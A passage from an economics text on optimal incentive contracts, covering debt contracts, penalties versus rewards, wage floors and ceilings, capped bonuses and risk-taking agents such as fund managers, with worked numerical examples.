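Innes also required that the principal never receive less when output is higher. Otherwise he might sabotage good results, or the agent might secretly add borrowed money to mediocre ones. Her pay therefore can't rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of output. The best contract pays her nothing up to some threshold and the whole surplus above it. This is a debt contract, in which she owes the principal a fixed sum and hands over all the output if it falls short.

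Suppose the risk-neutral mechanic who can't afford to buy the machine's output for $2,800 instead owes the owner $2,875 at the end of the month. If the machine runs, she pays in full and keeps $3,125. If it breaks down, the owner takes all $2,500 of output and she gets nothing. She averages $2,500, which just covers her alternative of $1,600 and the $900 she counts as the cost of careful work. The owner averages $2,800, his full first-best profit, so the floor on her pay doesn't reduce it.

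It becomes costly if her alternative is worse. If she could earn only $600 elsewhere, she would sign for a wage of $1,875 in a good month, but she needs $2,250 to be careful. The owner therefore has to leave her with $300 more than her alternative, after allowing for her effort.

The option contract for a risk-averse agent lets her keep only part of the output above the threshold, half in the example, because she needs insurance there too. Innes's agent keeps all of it. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) extends Innes's result to agents who differ in ways the principal can't see. If all types agree on which contracts give stronger incentives, the principal should offer everyone the same debt contract instead of a menu of contracts. *The form of incentive contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2012) finds that debt is best when the return to incentives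 is higher in luckier states, and a bonus with a cap is best when the return is lower in those states.

### Penalties or rewards

A wage floor limits the penalty for poor results, so the principal has to rely more on rewards for good ones, which may cost more. In the three-result job, the cheapest contract that penalizes only a poor result pays $44.44 for it and $177.78 for anything better, at an average cost of $151.11. A contract that rewards only a good result pays $256 for it and $87.11 otherwise, at an average cost of $154.67. Effort lowers the chance of a poor result and raises the chance of a good one by 0.3 each, but a worker who makes the effort gets a poor result only half as often as a good one, so the penalty exposes her to less risk. Any floor above $44.44 rules out the cheaper contract.

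Chaigneau makes a more general case for penalties, under the same assumptions as his case against convex pay: an agent who cares only about mean and variance, and symmetric noise. The contract pays a low wage below some cutoff and a high wage above it. If the gap between the wages is Δ, the cutoff is p above expected output, and ω is the weight the agent puts on variance, her marginal gain from effort is

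Δ·φ(p)·[1 + ωΔ(1 − 2Φ(p))]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the noise. The term in square brackets is above 1 if the cutoff is below expected output and less than 1 if it is above. Harder work makes a rare penalty rarer still, which makes her pay safer. It makes a rare reward more common, which makes her pay riskier.

The difference can be large. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, Δ = 2, and ω = 0.25. A cutoff one standard deviation below expected output gives her a marginal gain of 0.65, while a cutoff one standard deviation above it gives her 0.32. The variance of her pay is the same in both cases.

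Chaigneau proves that the lower wage in such a contract should always equal the floor. If the floor is low, the cutoff is below expected output and most agents who work get the higher wage. If the floor is high, a penalty that motivates the agent would also leave her a surplus, and the principal may do better with a reward for unusually good results. Chaigneau adds that measured pay can be misleading when contracts rely on penalties, because agents who fear a penalty rarely incur one, so their pay hardly varies even if their incentives are strong.

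An agent who cares only about mean and variance is not prudent, though. With expected utility, a penalty and a reward at cutoffs equally far from expected output need the same gap in utility, so which is cheaper depends on how fast the cost of providing utility rises. The penalty is cheaper if prudence is less than three times absolute risk aversion. With constant relative risk aversion, this means the penalty is cheaper when γ is above ½, the two cost the same at ½, and the reward is cheaper below it. Chaigneau's conclusion therefore holds for most plausible levels of risk aversion, as long as the principal can impose the penalty.

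### Withholding a promotion instead

Even when pay has a floor, an employer can withhold other things, such as a promotion, a larger budget or permission to work from home. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) studies an employer who can reward a risk-neutral worker with non-negative payments and with prizes like these. The employer would give out some prizes even if incentives didn't matter, because promoting suitable people is profitable.

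Suppose the prize is a promotion, and a company would normally promote every junior employee who fits the senior job at least adequately. The best contract promotes fewer people than that after failure and more after success. After a bad year, turning down those who only just fit costs the company almost nothing, because they would have added little in the senior job, but each of them loses the whole value of a promotion. Small departures from the normal rule are therefore a cheaper incentive than money. Larger departures cost more, and the company adds a cash bonus for success only when a further dollar's worth of promotion would cost it more than a dollar.

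When the employer can use only money and can't observe effort, the floor can leave the worker with a surplus, like the 0.67 units in the three-result job. Madsen and colleagues find that when the employer can withhold prizes, the worker can end up worse off than if effort were observable. They also find that the employer should rely on large rewards in jobs where success is the revealing event, and on severe punishment in jobs where failure is.

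Prizes are useful in this way because of the floor on pay. A worker who could pay for a promotion would get one whenever it was worth more to both sides than it cost, and the employer would provide all incentives through pay. The same happens in the model when the worker's outside offer is good enough, because the employer then has to give the worker so much that there is no longer any gain from holding promotions back.

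## Capping pay after good results

Under many pay plans, pay stops rising once results reach a certain level. For example, a salesperson may earn no more than a fixed sum in commission each year. The wage formula can make pay flat at the bottom if there is a floor, but it doesn't by itself make pay flat at the top.

### Why the basic model has no cap

Under the wage formula, pay always rises with the score. So if better results always have higher scores and pay has no upper limit, the best wage rises with every improvement in the result.

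Risk aversion can make the wage schedule very flat at the top, but however much the agent dislikes risk, the principal can always do better than a completely flat stretch. In the three-result job, a contract that pays $44.44 for a poor result and $177.78 for anything better costs $151.11 on average. If the principal instead pays $45.79 for a poor result, $173.80 for a fair one and $180.45 for a good one, the worker is as well off as before and still willing to work, but average pay falls by 25 cents. Where the wage is flat, a small gap between two results adds almost no risk, because an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent after either of them. The gap also adds incentive, which lets the principal raise the low wage for a poor result.

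A cap therefore needs a further reason. (This assumes that only one deviation tempts the agent. With several, pay may be flat or even fall.)

### A ceiling on the wage

The simplest reason to cap pay is a ceiling imposed from outside the contracting problem. Kadan and Swinkels give several examples. A company can't pay a manager more than the company is worth, and it may not want its sales staff to earn more than their supervisors. A government or a board of trustees may limit professors' salaries, and charities face public pressure not to pay too much.

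With a floor of m, a ceiling of M and an increasing score, the formula becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = 1/u′(m), if λ + μ·score(x) is below 1/u′(m)

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·score(x), if it lies between the two limits

1/u′(w(x)) = 1/u′(M), if it is above 1/u′(M)

The reasoning for a floor applies in reverse to a ceiling. When pay is at the ceiling, giving the agent one more unit of utility would be worth more to the principal than it would cost, so the principal would like to pay more but can't.

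As with a floor, the principal can't just cut the wages that exceed the cap. If he lowered the good wage in the three-result job from $202.27 to $196 and changed nothing else, the worker would stop making an effort. To restore the incentive, he also has to pay less after bad results.

| Ceiling | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $57.09 | $144.00 | $202.27 | $149.93 |
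| $196.00 | $53.78 | $152.11 | $196.00 | $150.00 |
| $185.00 | $48.09 | $167.21 | $185.00 | $150.50 |
| $177.78 | $44.44 | $177.78 | $177.78 | $151.11 |

The utility of the good wage must exceed that of the poor wage by 6.67 units, so if the ceiling is lowered, the principal must also cut the poor wage. He then raises the fair wage to keep the worker willing to sign. This doesn't weaken her incentive, because a fair result is equally likely with and without effort. A lower ceiling therefore widens the gap between the poor and fair wages and narrows the gap between the fair and good wages. Without a ceiling, utility rises by 4.44 units from the poor wage to the fair wage and by 2.22 units from the fair wage to the good wage. With a ceiling of $177.78, the fair and good wages are equal, and the full 6.67-unit difference is between the poor and fair wages.

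The lowest ceiling that works is $177.78, at which the wage for a fair result also reaches the ceiling. If v is the utility of the highest wage allowed, the worker gets at most v after a fair or good result and v − 6.67 after a poor one. Her average is at most v − 1.33, and effort costs her 2 units, so the job gives her at most v − 3.33. She can get 10 elsewhere, so v must be at least 13.33, the utility of $177.78. With a lower ceiling, any contract she would accept gives her too little reason to work.

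The ceiling therefore adds little to expected pay until it is too low for the principal to induce effort. Lowering it all the way to $177.78 adds only $1.18, whereas raising the floor to $87.11 added $4.74. But under a high floor the principal can still induce effort by paying enough for a good result, which a low ceiling prevents. The ceiling doesn't leave the worker with a surplus, because the principal can still cut her pay after poor results.

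A pay ceiling restricts the principal more when the worker has a better outside offer. Under the $196 ceiling, the principal can induce effort as long as the worker could earn no more than $113.78 by idling elsewhere. The ceiling costs the principal 7 cents a day if the worker could earn $100 that way, but if the worker could earn $115, the principal can't induce effort at all.

A wage floor and ceiling together can make it impossible to motivate effort, whatever the worker's alternatives. With a floor of $81 and a ceiling of $196, the largest possible gap in utility is 14 − 9 = 5, which is less than the 6.67 she needs to exert effort. Kadan and Swinkels mention that Swedish labour law set such bands for many professions during much of the 1980s.

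Some rules limit the bonus relative to fixed pay instead. Suppose the worker's bonus can't exceed her fixed pay, so she can earn at most twice as much after a good result as after a poor one. The cheapest contract that induces effort then pays $259 for a poor or fair result and $518 for a good one, or $363 on average. Most principals would pay a flat $100 and give up on effort. The European Union has a rule of this kind for banks. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2019), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks responded by raising fixed pay, apparently enough to retain their executives, but that risk-adjusted performance got worse.

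Like a floor, a ceiling can change the wage the principal offers even when the agent is never paid the maximum. Suppose effort adds $50.50 to expected output in the three-result job. Without a ceiling, inducing effort costs $49.93 more than paying a flat $100, so the principal induces it. With a ceiling of $177.78, inducing effort costs $51.11 more, so he pays the flat $100 instead.

### When the ceiling itself rises with output

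If the principal has no money except what the job produces, the wage cannot exceed the output. The machine repairman's best wage, which was (x/2 + ¼)² for a running time of x, can exceed this limit. Kadan and Swinkels point out that such a wage grows into an ever larger multiple of output. It is more than the output once the machine has run for more than 2.91, nearly six times its average life. It is also more than the output if the machine fails almost at once, because the repairman gets 1/16 even for a running time of zero.

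After results like these, the principal pays the repairman the most possible, which is the entire output. That limit grows with the running time, so the repairman's pay still rises without a fixed cap.

A cap on pay may itself provide an incentive. A firm that owes its manager a fixed wage R, but can pay it only out of output, pays the smaller of R and output. The manager then has some reason to avoid bad results, even though her contract promises a fixed wage. Kadan and Swinkels prove that the principal never wants less effort than the agent would exert under the flattest contract the agent would accept, as long as neither the minimum nor the maximum on pay rises faster than output.

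### A ceiling and a risk-neutral agent

When the agent is risk-neutral, the principal has no reason to raise pay gradually with results. An extra dollar of pay always costs the principal a dollar, and it is worth more than a dollar to him wherever the score is high enough. He therefore pays the ceiling for every result above some threshold and the floor for every result below it.

In *Optimal Incentive Contracts With Bonus Caps*, Chi and Olsen (2025) prove that, under a condition on the signal of effort, the best contract with a capped bonus pays the maximum bonus whenever the likelihood ratio passes a threshold. If the principal had to deter only small deviations, the threshold would be at a score of zero, but it can be elsewhere when larger deviations matter.

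### Good results that stop being informative

Pay can also stop rising because better results are no longer stronger evidence of effort. Holmstrom derived deductibles from the case in which care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. The same reasoning can cap a reward. Suppose a chemist finds a useful compound with probability 0.8 if she makes an effort and 0.4 if she doesn't, and luck alone determines what the compound is worth. Every discovery then has a score of 0.5. If her utility and alternatives are the same as in the day's job with two results, she should get $169 for any discovery, whatever it is worth, and $64 for none.

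When output is effort plus noise, the shape of the noise determines how the score behaves at the top. If h is the density of the noise, the score is −h′/h, as Azevedo and Wolff list in their table of common distributions. Let z be the difference between actual and expected output, in standard deviations. The scores are then

- normal noise: z
- logistic noise: 1.81·tanh(0.907z)
- Laplace noise: 1.41 if z is positive, −1.41 if it is negative
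- Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom: 4z/(1 + z²)

As output rises, the normal score increases without limit, while the logistic score levels off at 1.81. The Laplace score takes only two values, so Wang's example had only two wages. The Student's t score peaks one standard deviation above expected output and then falls back towards zero.

To see what this does to pay, take an agent with utility √w whose first-best wage is $144. At the intended effort, the extra work needed to raise expected output costs her 2 units of utility per standard deviation, and we assume that only small deviations tempt her. The formula gives √w = 12 + 2·score/Var(score). (The normal column ignores outputs more than six standard deviations below the expected level, where the lowest possible wage of zero would bind.)

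| Output compared with expected | Normal | Logistic | Laplace | Student's t | Student's t, if pay may not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | $36 | $76 | $112 | $117 | $103 |
| −1 | $100 | $93 | $112 | $100 | $103 |
| −0.5 | $121 | $112 | $112 | $108 | $108 |
| +0.5 | $169 | $180 | $180 | $185 | $185 |
| +1 | $196 | $207 | $180 | $196 | $192 |
| +3 | $324 | $233 | $180 | $174 | $192 |
| +5 | $484 | $234 | $180 | $163 | $192 |
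| Expected pay | $148.00 | $147.65 | $146.00 | $146.00 | $146.02 |

With this utility function, pay is convex in the score, so the flat tops in the table arise only because higher output eventually adds little or no evidence of effort. With Laplace noise, an output five standard deviations above the expected level is exactly as good a sign of effort as one slightly above it. With logistic noise, pay never stops rising, but at three standard deviations above the expected level it is within a dollar of its limit. An employer who rounded the schedule would probably write it as a capped bonus.

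Student's t noise has fat tails, so luck alone produces extreme results fairly often. A very high output is therefore mostly a sign of luck, and a little more effort would hardly have changed its probability. An output two standard deviations above the expected level is no better evidence of effort than an output half a standard deviation above it.

### From a falling wage to a flat top

The falling wage in the Student's t column gives the agent the same reason for sabotage as in Stole's example. An agent whose output is three standard deviations above the expected level could raise her pay from $174 to $196 by destroying some of that output. An agent whose output is one standard deviation below the expected level could also earn more by reducing it further. So the principal again has to choose a wage schedule that never falls as output rises.

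The best such schedule is flat at both ends. The top flat part begins 0.66 standard deviations above expected output, before the score peaks. The single wage there has to reflect the average score of the results it covers. If the flat part began at the peak, that average would be lower than the score at the peak, and pay would have to drop there. It therefore begins where the score equals the average score of all better results, which is 1.84 in this example. About 17% of agents who work reach the top flat part.

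In this example, the ban on falling wages costs the principal only 2 cents. A different utility function would change the wages but not the output at which pay stops rising, because that output depends only on the noise.

When noise has fat tails, very low outputs are also weak evidence of low effort, so a schedule with a flat top still can't punish an agent much for giving up altogether. Azevedo and Wolff tested 25 combinations of noise, preferences and costs. Deterring small deviations from the intended effort was enough to deter large ones in all of them except those with Student's t noise.

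### Limits on how steep pay can be

In *The form of incentive contracts*, Poblete and Spulber find a third reason for a cap. Their agent is risk neutral and has no money, and as in Innes's model, her pay can't fall when output rises and can't rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of output. The principal must choose the levels of output at which the agent keeps the extra dollars.

Suppose a grower looks after an owner's greenhouse. A poor crop is worth nothing, a fair one $200 and a good one $500. In a mild winter the crop usually does well whether or not she tends it, but in a hard one her care can save part of it. The probabilities of a poor, fair and good crop are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with care, and 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35 without it. Care costs her the equivalent of $60, and she could earn $75 elsewhere without effort.

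If the owner pays her a dollar more for every result that is at least fair, it costs him 90 cents on average and raises her gain from taking care by 40 cents. If he pays a dollar more only for a good result, it costs him 40 cents on average but raises her gain by only 5 cents. Her gain therefore rises by about 44 cents for each dollar he spends on the first raise, but by only 12.5 cents for each dollar he spends on the second, so he should pay her more for a fair result than for a poor one, and the same for a good result as for a fair one.

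| Contract | Fair | Good | Average pay | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage of $75, no care | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $130.00 |
| Bonus capped at $150 | $150.00 | $150.00 | $135.00 | $165.00 |
| 63% share of the crop | $126.32 | $315.79 | $189.47 | $110.53 |
| Debt of $87.50 | $112.50 | $412.50 | $221.25 | $78.75 |

The last three contracts pay nothing for a poor result, and each gives the agent just enough reason to take care. With the capped bonus, the owner earns as much as he would if he could observe whether she takes care. With either of the other two, he would earn more by paying a flat wage and accepting careless work.

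Poblete and Spulber call the incentive per dollar the critical ratio. When luck θ varies continuously and output is x(θ, a), it is

critical ratio = f(θ)/(1 − F(θ)) · x_a/x_θ

where f and F are the density and cumulative distribution of luck, and x_a and x_θ measure how much output rises with a little more effort and a little more luck. Making pay steeper at one level of output strengthens the incentive only if luck puts the result at that level, which explains the f in the formula. But it raises pay after every better result too, which explains the 1 − F. The first factor is known as the hazard rate. The second shows how much luck it would take to replace a unit of effort.

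The agent should keep every extra dollar where the critical ratio is above some cutoff and none where it is below. If the ratio rises with luck, the contract is debt, as Innes found. If it falls with luck, the agent gets the smaller of output and a fixed sum R, which is a capped bonus. The principal then gets whatever is left above R, so he holds the option. If the ratio is constant, all contracts that induce the same effort and pay the same for the worst result are equally good, including a simple share of output.

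The critical ratio at a given result is also the average score of all results at least as good. So if the score increases with the result, the critical ratio does too, and a cap can't arise in this way. Poblete and Spulber prove this and show that the ratio can increase even if the score doesn't always do so. In the greenhouse, the score is −4 for a poor crop, 0.7 for a fair one and 0.125 for a good one, so a good crop is weaker evidence of care than a fair one.

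Their cap is related to the flat top under Student's t noise, because in both cases the principal would sometimes like to pay less for a better result. If the grower could earn only $20 elsewhere, the cheapest contract without a ban on falling pay would give her $171.43 for a fair crop and nothing for a good one. With the ban, the owner again pays $150 for either crop.

A capped bonus is most likely when effort and luck are substitutes, meaning effort matters most when luck is bad. The hazard rate also falls for some distributions of luck with rare but huge windfalls, such as the Pareto, and the gamma and Weibull with a shape parameter below 1. But a falling hazard rate isn't enough to make a capped bonus optimal. If effort multiplies luck, the second factor rises in proportion to θ, and with Weibull luck the critical ratio then rises for every value of the shape parameter. If effort simply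 adds to luck, the second factor is constant, but effort also raises the lowest possible output, which the analysis has to allow for. Poblete and Spulber expect debt to be the more common case.

### Does risk sharing explain capped bonuses?

*Aversion to the Variability of Pay and the Structure of Executive Compensation* (Chaigneau, 2015) suggests that executives' aversion to variable pay helps explain why companies cap their bonuses. The argument relies on a proof that, with symmetric noise, convex pay is never best for an executive who cares only about the mean and variance of her pay.

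This is a good argument against convex pay, but it doesn't lead to a cap. A concave schedule can keep rising forever, as the best schedule does for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and normal noise. Chaigneau says that he does not derive the best contract. The paper also studies contracts with a single step, but these are flat at the top only because he considers no other shape there.

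The assumption that the executive cares only about the mean and variance of her pay also favours flat pay at the top. If ω is the weight she puts on variance, an extra dollar for a good result is worth nothing to her once that result pays 1/(2ω) more than her average pay. Someone with ω = 0.25 and an otherwise certain income would refuse a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5. An agent who maximises expected utility would always accept it, since more money always increases her utility. Chaigneau notes that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion also cares only about mean and variance if her wealth is normally distributed. But a cap makes her wealth non-normal, so the equivalence fails for capped contracts.

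His conclusion can reverse. He finds that concave pay is a mistake if effort makes performance more variable as well as better and the executive is close to risk neutral. He therefore expects managers who innovate to have more convex pay.

Risk sharing without hidden effort doesn't usually produce a cap either. Under Borch's rule, the wage is flat everywhere if the principal is risk neutral and rises everywhere if both sides are risk averse. The exception is a principal who is risk averse only when profits are low, who would share bad results with the agent and pay a fixed wage above some point. But once he also has to motivate her, an increasing score makes pay rise in that range too. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter's prudent principal wants pay that is approximately concave, which is a weaker requirement than a cap. Efficient risk sharing therefore doesn't seem to explain bonus caps, though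 it can explain why pay rises slowly at the top, where a cap would make little difference.

### Telling the reasons apart

When a company introduces or strengthens a bonus and nothing else changes, the results above the plan's cap can help explain why the cap exists. If results far above the cap become more common by a larger percentage than results just above it, the score is still rising there, so the cap must come from a ceiling or from something outside this model. If the percentage increase is similar or smaller for results far above the cap, weak evidence is a plausible reason for the cap. These data are hard to get when few people exceed the cap, and agents who stop working once they reach it will distort them.

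The effect of a better outside offer is often easier to observe. The table applies when the offer is good enough to change the contract and the principal still wants about the same effort.

| Reason for the cap | Top wage after a better outside offer | Where pay stops rising | Pay below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | unchanged | usually at a lower result | rises with the score |
| Uninformative top results | higher | at the same result | rises with the score, or in a single step |
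| Limit on steepness | higher | at a higher result | the agent keeps every extra dollar |

Under the $196 ceiling, for example, raising the worker's outside wage from $100 to $113.78 raises the wage for a fair result from $152.11 to $196, while the wage for a good result stays the same. An agent with very low risk aversion can be an exception. When results are uninformative, the principal raises the whole schedule, including the top. With the grower's capped bonus, raising the outside offer from $75 to $80 raises the cap from $150 to $155.56.

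The third reason doesn't apply to most employees, as the last column shows. A salesperson who earns a 5% commission up to a limit keeps only five cents of each extra dollar of sales before she reaches it. If the limit equals her supervisor's salary and rises whenever the supervisor gets a raise, it is almost certainly a ceiling.

In *Regulating Executive Pay*, Dittrich and Städter study a firm and a manager who bargain over the contract, and find that a legal limit on bonuses reduces effort and welfare even if the limit is higher than the bonus the two sides would have agreed on without it.

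If a cap fits none of these patterns, the agent may be able to gamble with the results, she may have an attitude to risk that expected utility doesn't describe, or the cap may serve a purpose other than motivating effort. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) solves the gambling problem by making the agent's utility concave in output. *Aligning Incentives by Capping Bonuses* (Arya, Glover and Mittendorf, 2007) gives an example of another purpose, showing that a cap can make an impatient chief executive less strict when choosing projects.

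## When the agent can also choose the risk

So far the agent has chosen only how hard to work, and the rest of the outcome has depended on luck. Many agents also choose how much risk to take. A fund manager picks investments, a salesperson picks which clients to pursue, and a chief executive picks projects. The pay schedule then affects both their effort and the risk they take.

### A manager just below her target

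Suppose a fund manager earns $100,000 a year, plus a bonus of $50,000 if her fund returns at least 10%. In early December the fund is up 8%. If she moves everything into cash, she misses the bonus. But she can instead make a bet that adds 2 points with probability 0.8 and loses 8 points with probability 0.2. The bet is fair, so the fund's average return is still 8%, but she now has an 80% chance of the bonus. If the bet fails, she still earns the $100,000 she would have earned by holding cash, so she takes the bet however much she dislikes risk. She would also take a bet that loses 20 points instead of 8, although it lowers the fund's average return by 2.4 points.

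Bets with a small chance of a huge loss suit her even better. If the worst she can do is end the year at −40%, then from 8% she can gain 2 points with probability 0.96 by risking a loss of 48. In general, from any return x between −40% and 10%, a fair bet gives her the bonus with probability (x + 40)/50. The investors wrote a contract with a jump at 10%, but with these bets her expected bonus rises steadily by $1,000 for each point of return up to 10% and is flat after that. Working to get from 8% to 10% therefore adds only $2,000 to her expected bonus, whereas it would add $50,000 if she couldn't gamble.

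A fair bet raises the agent's average pay wherever the wage schedule is convex, because the average lies on a straight line above the curve. She gains from the bet only where her utility from the wage is also convex. The machine repairman's best wage, (x/2 + ¼)², is convex, but his utility from it is x + ½, a straight line, so he gains nothing from a fair bet.

### The concavity constraint

Barron and colleagues add this kind of gambling to the standard problem. Their agent chooses her effort, sees the output, and can then add any noise that leaves average output unchanged, at no cost. They prove that some optimal contract makes the agent's utility concave in output.

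The proof takes any contract and replaces it with one that pays the agent, after each output, a certain wage that gives her the same utility as her best gamble. Her incentive to work doesn't change, and she no longer has a reason to gamble. If she is risk averse, the new contract also saves the principal money. For example, if the fund manager's utility is √w and her fund is at −15%, her best bet gives her an even chance of being paid $100,000 or $150,000. This costs the investors $125,000 on average, but she would be just as happy with a certain $123,737.

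The argument assumes that the principal can't ask the agent to report output before the gamble and later punish any difference between the report and the final output. Barron and colleagues think this is realistic when output builds up gradually, because the principal can't tell when to ask.

When the agent can also choose the risk, the best wages depend on what each result is worth, because those values determine the odds of a fair gamble. The best wages didn't depend on those values when a risk-neutral principal only had to motivate effort.

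### Why a risk-neutral agent gets a straight line

In the earlier three-result job, effort changes the probabilities of a poor, fair and good result from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. We assume that the value of a fair result is halfway between the other two. We also assume for now that the worker is risk neutral, effort costs her the equivalent of $30, she could earn nothing elsewhere, and her wage can't be negative.

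If the agent can't gamble, the principal should pay her $100 for a good result and nothing otherwise, which costs him $40 on average. If she can, she will trade every fair result for an even chance of a good or a poor one. She still has just enough reason to work, but she now collects the $100 six times in ten, so the same wage costs him $60 on average.

Paying $50 for a fair result and $100 for a good one also costs $60 and gives her no reason to gamble. A risk-neutral principal is indifferent between the two contracts, but a risk-averse one prefers this linear one because her gambles under the other would make his profit riskier. A capped contract that pays $100 for a fair or a good result would cost $80.

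Barron and colleagues prove that linear pay is best for any risk-neutral agent with limited liability in their model. As in Innes's model, the principal would like to concentrate pay on the best results, but the concavity constraint stops him, and a straight line is as close as he can get without inviting gambles. He can replace any concave schedule with a straight line that pays the same at the worst possible output and gives the agent the same utility overall. The line pays less for low outputs and more for high ones. High outputs are better evidence of effort, so the agent works at least as hard.

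When the floor binds, this line pays the floor at the worst output the agent could produce and rises from there, which can make it expensive. If her share is 10% and the worst possible loss becomes $1 million larger, keeping the same share means paying her $100,000 more at every output. Barron and colleagues show that the effort the principal wants shrinks towards zero as the worst output gets arbitrarily bad. He therefore has a good reason to limit the losses she can cause, apart from avoiding the losses themselves.

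If gambling costs the agent something, pay can curve upward a little. Suppose it costs her k times the variance she adds to output, y. The best contract is then a straight line plus ky², the most convex schedule that still deters her from gambling.

The same mathematics applies to agents who move output over time. Suppose a salesperson sells 15 machines a month and gets $1,000 for any month with at least 20 sales. By moving orders around, she can report 20 sales in each of three months and none in the fourth, and collect the bonus three times. This is the fund manager's bet with fractions of time in place of probabilities. Linear pay is again best if the principal must use the same schedule every month.

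### Which wages change for a risk-averse agent

The constraint often has no effect when the agent is risk-averse. If the score is linear in output and no floor binds, the usual wage formula already makes utility concave under Jung's condition on prudence, which holds whenever γ is at least ½.

In the three-result job with utility √w, the best wages were $57.09, $144.00 and $202.27. The $144.00 wage for a fair result gives the worker a utility of 12. If she gambled that result on an even chance of the other two, her expected utility would be 10.89, so she keeps it.

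Where the formula would make the agent's utility convex in the result, the principal makes it linear instead. Elsewhere he follows the formula, with new values of λ and μ. Suppose the value of a fair result lies four fifths of the way from that of a poor result to that of a good one. A gamble with the same expected value as the fair result then has a 0.8 probability of a good result and a 0.2 probability of a poor one. Under the original wages, this gamble gives her an expected utility of 12.89, which is more than she gets from the fair result, so she would take it. To prevent this, the principal changes the wages to $51.84 for a poor result, $157.08 for a fair one and $192.28 for a good one. Expected pay rises by only 19 cents, to $150.12.

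Deterring gambling costs the principal far more when a wage floor has made pay resemble an option. With a floor of $87.11, the best wages were $87.11 for a poor or fair result and $256.00 for a good one. If the value of a fair result is again halfway between the other two, a worker with a fair result can gamble without risking any pay. To deter this, the principal has to raise the wage for a fair result to $160.44. Expected pay rises from $154.67 to $184.00, and the worker gets 1.33 more units of utility than she needs to sign.

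Barron and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the contract gives the agent more than she needs to sign it, her utility must follow a straight line from the worst output up to the output with a score of zero, so the flat stretch at the bottom of the option contract disappears. Above that output, her utility can flatten out.

### A bonus threshold for money managers

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, reach almost the opposite conclusion, that the best contract can be a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold. In their model, the investor and manager are both risk neutral, and the manager's pay can't be negative or fall as the return rises.

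The difference is that the manager sets the riskiness of the whole portfolio once, before she knows anything about the return. One level of risk is efficient, and both safer and riskier portfolios earn less on average.

For example, suppose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of r points and a mean of 8 − (r − 10)²/20. The efficient standard deviation is 10 points. The manager maximises her chance of beating the threshold:

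| Threshold | Standard deviation she chooses | Average return | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.5 | 6.5% | 71% |
| 8% | 10.0 | 8.0% | 50% |
| 12% | 13.4 | 7.4% | 37% |

Setting the threshold at the efficient portfolio's mean gives the manager the right incentive to choose that portfolio, because any other would exceed the threshold less than half the time. If a manager who makes no effort can only hold a safe asset that returns less than 8%, a bonus of twice her effort cost achieves the first best, since she gets it half the time if she works and never if she doesn't. A linear contract can't do this because it would have to take money from her after bad returns to avoid overpaying her.

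Usually, though, a lazy manager can buy shares at random and sometimes win the bonus. If her chance of winning is 0.3 and a hard-working manager's is 0.5, the investor has to pay 2.5 times the effort cost on average to get the manager to work. Palomino and Prat prove that a bonus contract is still among the best if the first-order approach works, but the threshold now also has to limit this overpayment. A higher threshold reduces the lazy manager's chance of winning by a larger proportion than the hard-working manager's. A lower one makes both more cautious, so luck obscures the difference in their effort less.

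They find that when effort has only a small effect on returns, the second consideration outweighs the first if changing the risk lowers the average return only slightly. The investor then sets a low threshold and gets an overly cautious portfolio. The example above only just meets this condition. Managers who can change the risk with little loss of return should therefore end up taking too little of it. This is surprising, but it follows from the assumption that investors take this ability into account when they choose the contract.

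Palomino and Prat acknowledge that real managers control their portfolios every day. They cite evidence that fund managers who are behind partway through the year take more risk and those who are ahead take less, and they conjecture that bonus contracts are less likely to be best in such a setting. They also say the result fails if either side is risk averse, because the best contract would then be smoother. Their case for a threshold is therefore weakest for someone like the manager in December, who can see how far she is from her bonus.

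### Capped options for a manager who avoids risk

In the models so far, extra risk beyond the efficient level does not benefit the principal. But companies often worry that a risk-averse manager will turn down risky projects that are worth taking. *Options in Compensation* (Flor, Frimor and Munk, 2011) studies a manager who chooses her effort and also divides the company's money between a riskless asset and a risky project. Investing more in the project raises the variance of output and, up to a point, its average.

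Very low and very high outputs are then signs that the manager invested. The best unrestricted contract rewards both extremes and pays least for an output somewhat below average. This contract is hard to use because she could destroy output or take unreasonable risks to reach the low outputs that pay well. If pay can't fall as output rises, the best contract is flat at first, then rises, and levels off at very high outputs.

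Flor and colleagues compute how much the company loses by using simpler contracts. They model restricted stock, the only bonus that US rules allowed at banks receiving bailout money after the 2008 crisis, as a linear contract. In the table, variance is proportional to investment raised to the power in the first column.

| Power | Company's payoff with options | With restricted stock | Loss from using stock |
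|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.331 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.205 | 36% |
| 1.25 | 0.299 (capped) | 0.207 | 31% |

Stock does badly because it exposes the manager to losses as well as gains, so she invests too little. In the first row, she invests 1.54 units under stock and 2.42 under options. Barron and colleagues found a straight-line wage best for an agent who doesn't mind risk and whose gambles produce nothing, but this manager dislikes risk and her risky investments are productive.

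In the last row, variance grows so fast with investment that uncapped options fail. A manager who can raise money without the company's knowledge would keep investing, because the options give her the gains from extreme results and protect her from the losses. Flor and colleagues prevent this by capping her pay once output is 2.5 standard deviations above its mean. Output exceeds that level only about 0.6% of the time, and the company's payoff with the cap is 0.299, only slightly below the 0.302 it could get if she had no access to extra money.

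This cap makes huge gambles pointless, even though almost nobody reaches it. The reason for it is unrelated to a ceiling or to weak evidence at the top. It also protects a company that misjudges the risks. If the company designs uncapped options for a power of 0.9 and the true power is 1.1, the manager invests 5.4 units instead of the expected 1.8. With the cap, she stays much closer to the plan. These effect sizes come from one set of assumptions about production and preferences, so they are better evidence that a cap can matter than of how much it usually does.

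### Paying for initiative

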